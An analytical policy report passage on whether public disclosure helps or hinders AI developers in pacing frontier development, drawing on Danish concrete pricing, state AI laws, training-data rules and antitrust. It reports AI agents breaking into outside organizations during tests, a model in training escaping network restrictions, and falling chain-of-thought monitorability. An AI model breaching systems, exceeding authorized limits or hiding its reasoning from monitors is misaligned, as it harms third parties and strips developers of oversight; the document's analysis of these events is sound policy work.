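In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices buyers paid for ready-mixed concrete. Sellers posted official prices but gave customers confidential discounts, averaging a quarter or more of the official price. The authority expected that once buyers could see what others paid, they would shop around and sellers would compete harder. It collected invoices from 18 production sites for two standard grades of concrete and published each site's figures about once a quarter, roughly three months after the sales.

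*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices for the two grades instead rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent. The first figures came out in April 1994, and by July prices around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, had risen by 20 to 25 percent. Prices there had varied by as much as 30 percent around the average, but the range narrowed to between 2 and 4 percent, and the largest discounts disappeared. The authority stopped publishing the figures in 1996.

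Albaek and colleagues argue that publishing discounts weakened competition between concrete sellers. Concrete must reach the customer within about two hours, so fewer than five sites can usually serve any one buyer. When discounts were secret, a seller could win an order by undercutting the others. Publication let competitors see the discount and respond with their own, so each seller had less to gain by offering one. Prices could then stay high even if the sellers never discussed them, which economists call tacit collusion.

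The study's main weakness is its lack of a comparison group. Albaek and colleagues had no data from other regions, and the authority refused to give them prices from before publication, so they could only rule out other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete plants had plenty of spare capacity. They had used only about 41 percent of their capacity in 1987, when output was more than 50 percent higher than in 1994. Wages were flat, and cement became cheaper. Their explanation also fits the much smaller price rises in Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half the sites, and in northern Jutland, where sellers may have had little local competition to begin with.

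They also cite two studies of a US law that made railroads disclose the terms of contracts with individual customers. Both concluded that freight rates rose because the railroads could coordinate more easily.

#### The same mechanism in a race

The mechanism that harmed Danish builders is similar to the one that would make pacing possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an AI developer holds back because its rivals would see it speed up and respond. The concrete sellers seem to have held back from cutting prices for much the same reason. The Danish case gives some support to the idea that competitors can restrain themselves without a formal agreement once they can see one another's conduct.

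It also suggests that the information must be credible to competitors. Albaek and colleagues explain that the sellers' trade association could not easily have collected the prices itself, because a seller that wanted to give secret discounts would also want to misreport them. Competitors would not have believed the figures without costly monitoring. The authority's figures came from actual invoices. Self-reported progress from AI companies would raise the same doubts as self-reported prices.

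| | Danish concrete | Frontier AI under the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| What competitors can see | Actual prices for two standard grades | Frameworks and reports that each company writes in its own terms |
| Who checks it | A public authority, using invoices | From 2028 in Illinois, an independent auditor |
| How old the information is | About three months | Internal models stay confidential until release; audits are yearly |
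| Number of competitors | Fewer than five near most buyers | A small number of leading developers, some of them abroad |
| Reward for holding back | Higher profit at once | A lower risk of disaster, at the cost of slower growth |

The last row is the biggest obstacle. Each concrete seller earned more as soon as the others stopped discounting, whatever it thought about the future. An AI developer that slows down gives up growth in return for less danger, so developers that doubt the danger would see no reward. Progress in AI is also much harder to measure than the price of concrete, so a developer could break a limit without its competitors noticing.

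Seeing what their competitors do could also help AI companies coordinate in ways that harm the public. If they could see one another's prices or safety spending, they might settle on high prices or weak safeguards as easily as on a slower pace of development. This risk is one reason antitrust regulators are wary of competitors exchanging information. A rule that published whether each company had stayed within a safety limit, but nothing about its prices or customers, would give companies less information they could use to coordinate in these ways.

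### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of these industries offered a prize that went entirely to one winner. Drug development comes closest, since companies spend heavily on parallel projects and patents reward whoever is first, but a company that loses one market can sell a different drug. A concrete seller that loses an order can bid for the next one. Companies that expect to keep competing for years have less reason to take the risks that close rivals take in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

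These industries also faced no risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every competitor. A dirty kitchen can make its own customers ill, and a failed drug can lose its developer a fortune, but the harm would not destroy all their rivals. The studies measured spending, abandoned projects, prices, scores and illness. None tested whether a company took more risks with public safety after learning that a rival was close behind, so they neither support nor contradict the central prediction of the one-shot models. They are more useful as evidence about copying, proprietary costs and when competitors hold back.

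The patent rule also reached foreign competitors in a way that state AI laws cannot. Most other countries already published applications at 18 months, and Congress wanted American researchers to see sooner what foreign inventors were working on. Foreign inventors seeking US patents had to disclose too, and citations to their patents rose the most. A foreign AI developer beyond the reach of the state laws can read what American companies publish without disclosing anything itself.

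Researchers will have difficulty running a similar study on the AI laws themselves. Few companies are above the revenue limit, and most of them will face the same state rules at about the same time, so there will be no similar group without the rule to compare them with. Smaller developers could serve as a comparison, but they differ from the leaders in many other ways. Most of the evidence will have to come from how these few companies behave as the rules take effect, when new models, incidents and political pressure will also be changing their behavior.

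## What AI developers have done as disclosure has grown

Any change in the leading developers' behavior in 2026 could have several causes. The first state AI disclosure law took effect that year, but developers' own models also broke into other organizations' computers, and politicians began asking questions. There is no control group to help separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of these other events.

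Developers' conduct bears on the claims that disclosure leads rivals to copy one another's safeguards, to relax their own, or to speed up. There is some evidence of copying, though mostly of promises and reporting practices. Two leading companies have said in writing that they may be less cautious depending on where their rivals stand. Examples of a developer speeding up because of a rival's disclosure are much harder to find.

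### Less about methods, more about safety

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* withheld the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited competition and safety, and said it would share more with outside parties who could help it weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Because both reasons supported withholding the details, outsiders could not tell how much each one mattered.

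The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies' openness that researchers have repeated over several years. It scores developers on 100 indicators, from the data they train on to the effects of the finished model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. It reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

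Changes in method explain part of both movements. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information in them on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers changed many indicators and raised the standard for several, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also had to gather information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

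Changes in rank are harder to explain this way. Among the six companies the index has covered in all three years, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Meta lost 29 points in the final year and OpenAI lost 14, while Anthropic lost 5 and Amazon lost 2.

Companies reveal least about how people use their models and about two kinds of method information, their training data and their computing power. They publish many test results, but often with too little detail for others to reproduce them.

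IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. If so, the "race to the top" that supporters of transparency hope for may stop well short of full transparency. The pattern also fits the proprietary cost explanation, since companies at the frontier have more to lose from being copied. Another possible explanation is that business customers demand more information from their suppliers.

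Developers have published more about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Given the timing, the laws probably influenced what these companies wrote, but fuller frameworks don't show whether the companies also became more careful.

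Publication seems to help safety practices spread. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to comply with California's law, says its approach draws on industry best practice and on the idea of Responsible Scaling Policies, which the research organization METR introduced. In October 2026 OpenAI also reorganized its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the change echoes the written "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its models. The resemblance makes copying plausible but does not prove it, and OpenAI was also under pressure after one of its agents had broken into another company's systems.

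### Promises that depend on rivals

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a type of capability if another developer builds or releases a system with high capability of that type but without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

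OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions on using the clause. Before lowering its safeguards, the company must "rigorously confirm" what its rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

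Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60 percent. The argument for the clause is that an attacker can now use the rival's model, so OpenAI's extra strictness prevents less harm than before. OpenAI could then lower its own figure, though not to 60 percent or below. But if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one would set the minimum for all of them.

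A rival's disclosures help determine whether OpenAI may use the clause. If a rival admits that its safeguards are weak, or an Illinois auditor finds that the rival has broken its own framework, OpenAI has better evidence that the clause applies. OpenAI can't use the clause if the rival proves that its safeguards are strong.

Secrecy about a rival's safeguards makes a lapse harder to confirm, which keeps OpenAI's own safeguards in place. But secrecy can also weaken them. The internal group that decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient also considers the risk from other companies' models and "any public evidence" of how those companies protect them. If a rival kept good safeguards secret, the group might overestimate the existing danger and so underestimate how much OpenAI's own release would add to it.

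Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This condition depends on information about how Anthropic's capabilities compare with its competitors'. The Future of Life Institute has since urged the company to reverse part of the new policy.

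This resembles the behavior of the leader in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, which can put safety first only when its lead is large. The condition has a rationale, since a company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful competitor. It also means that evidence published by a rival can weaken Anthropic's reason to pause if it shows the rival has nearly caught up. Evidence of a wide gap would strengthen that reason.

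Both conditions describe when a company may be less cautious. Pacing requires companies to promise to slow down if their rivals do, and neither condition includes that promise.

#### What the companies promise by law

Anthropic weakened its promise less than two months after California began enforcing developers' published frameworks. The timing fits the concern that companies will promise less once they face penalties for breaking their own rules. Semafor's account suggests competition was the reason, but both motives could have contributed.

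OpenAI keeps the commitments required by California's law in its Frontier Governance Framework. Its separate Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says "remains the foundation" of its approach, covers practices that go beyond the law. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and the rules on assessing and reducing risk contain no exception for a rival's behavior. If OpenAI used its marginal-risk clause, it would still have to meet this standard or revise it publicly.

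The legal standard, however, leaves a lot to judgment. OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as "exploratory" and says they may change substantially. Loss of control includes a model evading its developer's oversight, the kind of failure that worried people most in 2026.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the marginal-risk clause. It would have to announce doing so, and its public statements in 2026 describe tighter safeguards. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the clause may be changed or removed.

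### California's law in its first year

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues published in November 2026, is mainly a guide to putting California's law into practice. It treats basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The study calls the law a critical first step, and says California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Its summary does not claim that the law has changed how developers behave.

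Some of the study's contributors have since joined the institutions it concerns. One now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another works at Anthropic. A member of the study's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the state's first anonymized summaries are not due until 2027, as the security company ObjectSecurity explains. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank, called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument supports the law's design and does not depend on the first year's results.

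The law's definition of a critical safety incident also excludes many serious events. According to the National Law Review's summary, it covers deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that a clause like the one on deception can determine whether a company must report an event that has not yet done harm.

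If a model broke into another company's computers but injured nobody and did limited damage, its developer would probably have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The most revealing disclosures of 2026 may therefore have been ones the law did not require.

Reports on the models that companies use internally, such as the confidential summaries California receives, are hard to verify without access to the models and the systems around them, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The paper suggests that developers publish redacted versions, which would take little extra work because they already have to write the originals. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a common format that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the European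 Union. This would make companies easier to compare, but someone would still have to check that the reports were accurate.

### Incidents, pauses and pledges in 2026

The most visible changes in behavior followed a series of security failures.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic models broke into three real organizations during badly configured tests | Anthropic disclosed it on July 30 |
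| July 11–13 | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 |
| August 7 | OpenAI said its coming model, Astra, might have reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules | OpenAI announced it |
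| August 18 | OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run | OpenAI announced it |
| August 31 | Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks | Anthropic announced it |
| September 12 | Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier and promised to admit embedded evaluators; OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this | Both made public statements |
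| September 20 | An OpenAI model in training got around network restrictions; OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | OpenAI reported it by September 25 |
| September 28 | OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal reported it |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

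Outsiders sometimes heard of an incident within days, but they did not learn of Anthropic's earliest one for at least three months. Some of the delay may arise because developers do not always know what their models have done. OpenAI identified its agents as the Hugging Face attackers nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which was not running at the time, would probably have caught the activity. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident does not make the developer discover it sooner.

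#### Embedded evaluators and the employees' letter

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

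This is the clearest case of one leading developer copying another's safeguard because it was public. But the developer copied only a promise, and admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. The value of the promise depends on what the evaluators may see and whom they may tell. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, which outsiders can use to judge the pledges.

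About 1,400 employees of leading developers have also signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It adds that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The letter is good evidence that many insiders feel this pressure, but not that more disclosure would relieve it.

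### What caused the pauses

Disclosure may have caused part of this sequence. Hugging Face's announcement could have led OpenAI to look for the attacker among its own agents. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic revealed its incidents after OpenAI revealed its own, so OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to search its records, or made it easier to admit what it had already found. Either effect would be useful, because companies would learn of a shared weakness sooner.

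A simpler explanation for the pauses is that OpenAI had learned that its test environments could not reliably contain its models, and it would have had reason to fix them even if nobody else had known. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president for research and safety, as saying that work would stay on hold for as long as it took to meet the new requirements. OpenAI attributed the changes to its models' growing capabilities as well as to the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model itself and closer monitoring. A company would want these protections against thieves as well as against its own models.

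Publicity and politics gave OpenAI further reasons to act, and the causes of its September pause are hard to separate. OpenAI attributes the pause to the model that got around network restrictions on September 20. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says the model exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer that OpenAI had disclosed only hours earlier. Both could have contributed, since a company may respond more strongly to a fault when it expects to answer for it in public.

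OpenAI did not cite a rival's slowdown as a reason for its pauses. Anthropic had suffered similar failures and had its own repairs to make, though its pauses became public less than two weeks after OpenAI's, which might look to outsiders like a pacing arrangement. The sequence more closely resembles what happened in Krieger's study, where drug companies dropped projects when a competitor's failure revealed a problem they shared.

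In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company was "pacing the development and release" of its models. It cited its training pauses and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and said that new safety requirements were slowing its releases. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the delay to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, which depends on what rivals do, the restraint OpenAI describes depends on its own safety standards. OpenAI has not said that it would speed up again if rivals failed to slow down.

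#### Did rivals speed up?

OpenAI's August announcements gave competitors two reasons to hurry. In the first, OpenAI said that a model with exceptional hacking skills was on its way. OpenAI defines a "critical" model as one that can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In the second announcement, OpenAI said that it had paused some of its work, which gave competitors a chance to catch up.

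OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. Companies plan releases well in advance, so these dates don't show that anyone accelerated. To test whether disclosure led a company to accelerate, a researcher would need its internal schedule from before the announcements and a record of any later changes to its staff, computing power or safety testing. Public reports contain neither, so the absence of a clear case of acceleration is only weak evidence that disclosure does not speed up races.

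### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Advanced models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to do something harmful. Reading it helps only if the text is readable and reflects how the model reached its answer. But a developer might gain speed or capability by letting the model reason in a less readable form, and each company may hesitate to give up that gain unless its rivals do too.

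In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model could also do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe the scrutiny that followed, including questions to Altman from Senator Chris Van Hollen. OpenAI released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

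That conclusion is reasonable, but this case doesn't fully test it. The information came from the model's system card, a report that developers normally publish with a release, so most of the criticism arrived too late to affect the decision. Any effect would appear in how OpenAI trains later models. The episode does show a drawback of candor, since OpenAI might have faced fewer questions if it had described the problem more vaguely.

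OpenAI's rivals have made similar admissions. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind has called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although it says the reasoning remains legible. A shared technical trend could explain all three admissions. The rivals' models were probably well into development before OpenAI published its report, which counts against the argument that disclosure weakens safeguards because each company's admission makes the next one easier.

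Reporting practices have spread more clearly. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first for a normal release to include a measure of how much reading a model's reasoning improves monitoring. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish similar measures. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators that every developer should report. They find that each has appeared in at least one developer's reports, but no developer covers all five. The companies also use different tests, so one company could not easily tell from a rival's figures whether the rival's standards had slipped.

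Better assurance would require information that companies guard closely. An evaluator must know something about a model's design to judge whether the model still needs its written reasoning. Press reports suggested that Astra's unusual design lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Developers also have a competitive reason to hide the raw reasoning text, because rivals could use it to train their own models. Davies and Bearman would therefore give design details and raw reasoning only to qualified outsiders. Anthropic has said that it would generally try to share relevant design details with evaluators, but it warns of a high risk of leaks.

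### Models that rivals cannot see

Several of the most important disclosures of 2026 concerned models that the public could not use. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, the one that got around OpenAI's network restrictions was still in training, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not reach customers on schedule. Outsiders learned about these models because something had gone wrong or a newspaper found out.

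Required publications reveal much less about internal models than about released ones. OpenAI says that the risk procedures in its Frontier Governance Framework apply to models it has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might evade oversight. Rivals can learn a lot about a released model by using it, but the developer can cut off their access. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025, after OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tool in the run-up to the launch of GPT-5.

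Developers have occasionally let evaluators examine unreleased work. For a METR pilot study in early 2026, developers gave it access to internal models and the models' raw reasoning under agreed terms. But a company usually has to estimate its rivals' internal progress from what they have released. Anthropic's policy on pausing relies on such an estimate. If a competitor held back a strong model for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and this did not become public, Anthropic could wrongly believe it had a significant lead.

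## Trade secrets, compliance costs and antitrust

Lawmakers could require developers to publish more about unreleased models, but developers object that this would destroy trade secrets and cost money. Developers could also share this information directly with one another, but antitrust law limits what competitors may discuss or agree on. Most of the evidence on these objections comes from parties seeking a particular result in lawsuits or submissions to regulators. It shows what each party fears better than it measures what disclosure costs.

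### California's training-data law

AB 2013, a California law separate from SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems they have offered to the public since January 2022. Mondaq lists 12 subjects the summary must cover, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, when the developer collected them, whether it paid for them and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The developer must also say how it cleaned or processed the data and whether it used synthetic (AI-generated) data.

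Developers run many experiments to find out which data improve a model and how to prepare them, so a detailed summary would reveal information about their methods. The law does not specify how detailed a summary must be and has no exception for trade secrets.

The first summaries revealed very little that a competitor could not have guessed. According to Mondaq, OpenAI and Anthropic each covered the 12 subjects but named no datasets, only broad categories such as publicly available information, data from partners and users, and synthetic data. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that its data may include copyrighted material but does not explain how it collects public data. Anthropic says in its summary that it uses a general-purpose web crawler.

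Leading developers published even less in Europe. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for the training data summaries that the EU AI Act requires. Seven months after the duty took effect, they found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI that followed the official template, though some companies had published a paragraph or two. The EU could not yet impose fines. They assessed five summaries, mostly from open-source projects, and all but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model met the standard.

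Blankvoort and colleagues, whose research the Mozilla Foundation supported, argue that large companies can surely manage what small teams have done. This is a good answer to complaints about paperwork, but it does not address the complaint about trade secrets, because an open-source project that already shares its methods loses nothing by describing its data.

### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, over AB 2013, the state's training data law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public. According to the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues that the law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's property without compensation, compels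 it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

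xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on November 18. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes. The appeal concerns only the refusal to block the law temporarily, so xAI could lose it and still try to prove at trial that a summary would expose a specific secret.

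If the thin summaries comply with the law, they weaken xAI's case, because they suggest that a developer can obey it without revealing anything a rival could copy. If they do not comply, the law requires more than OpenAI or Anthropic has been willing to publish, and xAI's fear is more reasonable. Neither the court nor California has settled how much detail is enough. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, compares the summary to an ingredient label and stresses that the law does not require developers to disclose datasets, algorithms or source code. That reading makes the law easier to defend but limits what the public can learn. According to Popular AI, an illustrator might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

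#### Facts and opinions

American courts apply a lenient test to laws that make a company publish facts about its product. The information must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", and publishing it must not be unduly burdensome. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that many proposed AI disclosures would fail this test because they make developers give opinions about speculative risks. He cites two Ninth Circuit decisions against California, one on a duty to assess risks to children and the other on a duty to report how social media companies moderate content. He notes that the court applied constitutional limits even to reports that only the government would see.

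A ruling in favor of AB 2013 would not necessarily protect the state laws on frontier models, because the source of a company's data is a fact, while whether its model could cause a catastrophe is partly a judgment. Courts might therefore uphold the disclosures most useful for copying but strike down some that could reassure rivals. The frontier laws still have a defense, since a developer that describes its own tests and safeguards is mostly stating facts about its conduct.

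### What SB 53 lets developers redact

SB 53 lets a developer remove material from the documents it publishes, without getting permission first, if removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

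xAI's own conduct suggests that it found this law easier to accept. The brief supporting California cites a safety framework that xAI issued on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. The right to redact may be part of the reason, but xAI had also published safety material before the law required it.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the developer decides first what counts as a secret. Removing details of a training method protects it from copying without making the document much less useful to a rival seeking assurance, but the document becomes nearly worthless to that rival if the developer removes the capability level at which it would add safeguards. Readers of the published version cannot tell whether a redaction was justified. An Illinois auditor will be better able to judge because it can read the unredacted text.

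### Small developers and the thresholds

Perault's essay appears on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so gains when they face fewer rules. He argues that disclosure costs small companies more than large ones, because a company must pay lawyers and staff to avoid errors even if it earns little. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a startup may have none. He says startups then move people from product work to compliance, and the market becomes more concentrated.

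The usual reply is that the frontier laws exempt small companies. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for roughly $2 an hour. At those rates, training a model with 10^26 operations, the laws' threshold, would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Few startups spend that much, although the figure will fall as computing gets cheaper.

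Perault gives no figures for the cost of compliance. If a compliance program cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a developer at the $500 million threshold for the heaviest duties. It would take 10% from a developer with $50 million in revenue, which the threshold exempts from those duties.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue taken by a $5 million program |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 100% |
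| $50 million | 10% |
| $500 million (the threshold) | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% |

The threshold exempts the companies for which a16z's argument is strongest. Compliance still costs a company just above the threshold a hundred times more, as a share of revenue, than it costs one earning $50 billion. But a company that can afford frontier training is unlikely to fall behind because it spends 1 percent of its revenue on compliance.

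Companies that train frontier models but earn less than $500 million still have some duties under California's law, though lighter ones. With each new model, they must publish basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Perault, a critic of the law, proposes a similar fact sheet for startups, which would also include the release date and languages.

This exemption has a drawback for pacing, because a well-funded developer with little revenue could be close behind the leaders and have no duty to publish a safety framework. California also bases the exemption on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company takes on the full duties late. As a result, rivals would have the least information about the newcomers most likely to surprise them.

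AB 2013 strengthens a16z's argument because it has no threshold for revenue or computing power. Mondaq notes that it can reach a company that only retrains or fine-tunes someone else's model, if the changes are material. Perault points out that such a company may not know what data the original developer used. Still, most of these companies are far from the frontier, so their costs affect competition for customers more than the race to build the most capable models. If the rules did drive out a few serious contenders, the race models discussed earlier mostly imply that safety would improve, since extra competitors generally make a race riskier, but customers would have less choice.

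### Why an agreement to slow down is legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a joint pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

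Safety may be a poor defense even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a narrow pause meant to prevent catastrophe, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to test this.

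Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made a year's service worth 10 percent less. Their losses would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million. State attorneys general can also sue, and a promise of leniency from Washington does not bind them.

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". Companies can seek an exemption if their cooperation promotes progress and consumers share the benefit. In a discussion of pricing software, Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that European officials can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. The same principle could apply to AI companies that told one another their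 release plans.

Exchanging plans is risky in the United States too, even if nobody promises to slow down. A company that knows when its rivals will release their next models can safely delay its own. In a submission to federal regulators, a16z (2026) argued that sharing future plans for prices, output or innovation should "remain highly suspect". Many of the companies a16z invests in compete with the largest developers or buy from them, so it has an interest in preventing those developers from coordinating. But its concern applies directly to pacing, which depends on developers sharing such plans.

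#### Going through the government or an auditor

How rivals learn about one another affects the legal risk. The table draws mainly on Felstead's analysis of American law.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer reads public reports and decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer reports to a government body that keeps the reports confidential | Low, because competitors exchange nothing |
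| Each developer hires the same auditor, whose findings can trigger pauses at the others | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Developers agree with one another to pause | High, because a court could find the agreement illegal per se |
| A law requires every developer to stop at a set capability level | Little or none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead points out that commitment, notice to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Using an auditor does not entirely solve this problem, because if a failed test at one company stops work at another, the arrangement still limits output across competitors.

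Recent cases on pricing software suggest how antitrust law might treat auditors. According to Mayer Brown, two federal appeals courts asked whether the software pooled confidential information from competitors. By analogy, an auditor that checks each developer only against that developer's own records should carry little antitrust risk, while one that used a company's secret results to advise its rivals would carry more. An audit like the one in Illinois, which publishes a conclusion about compliance, is the less risky kind.

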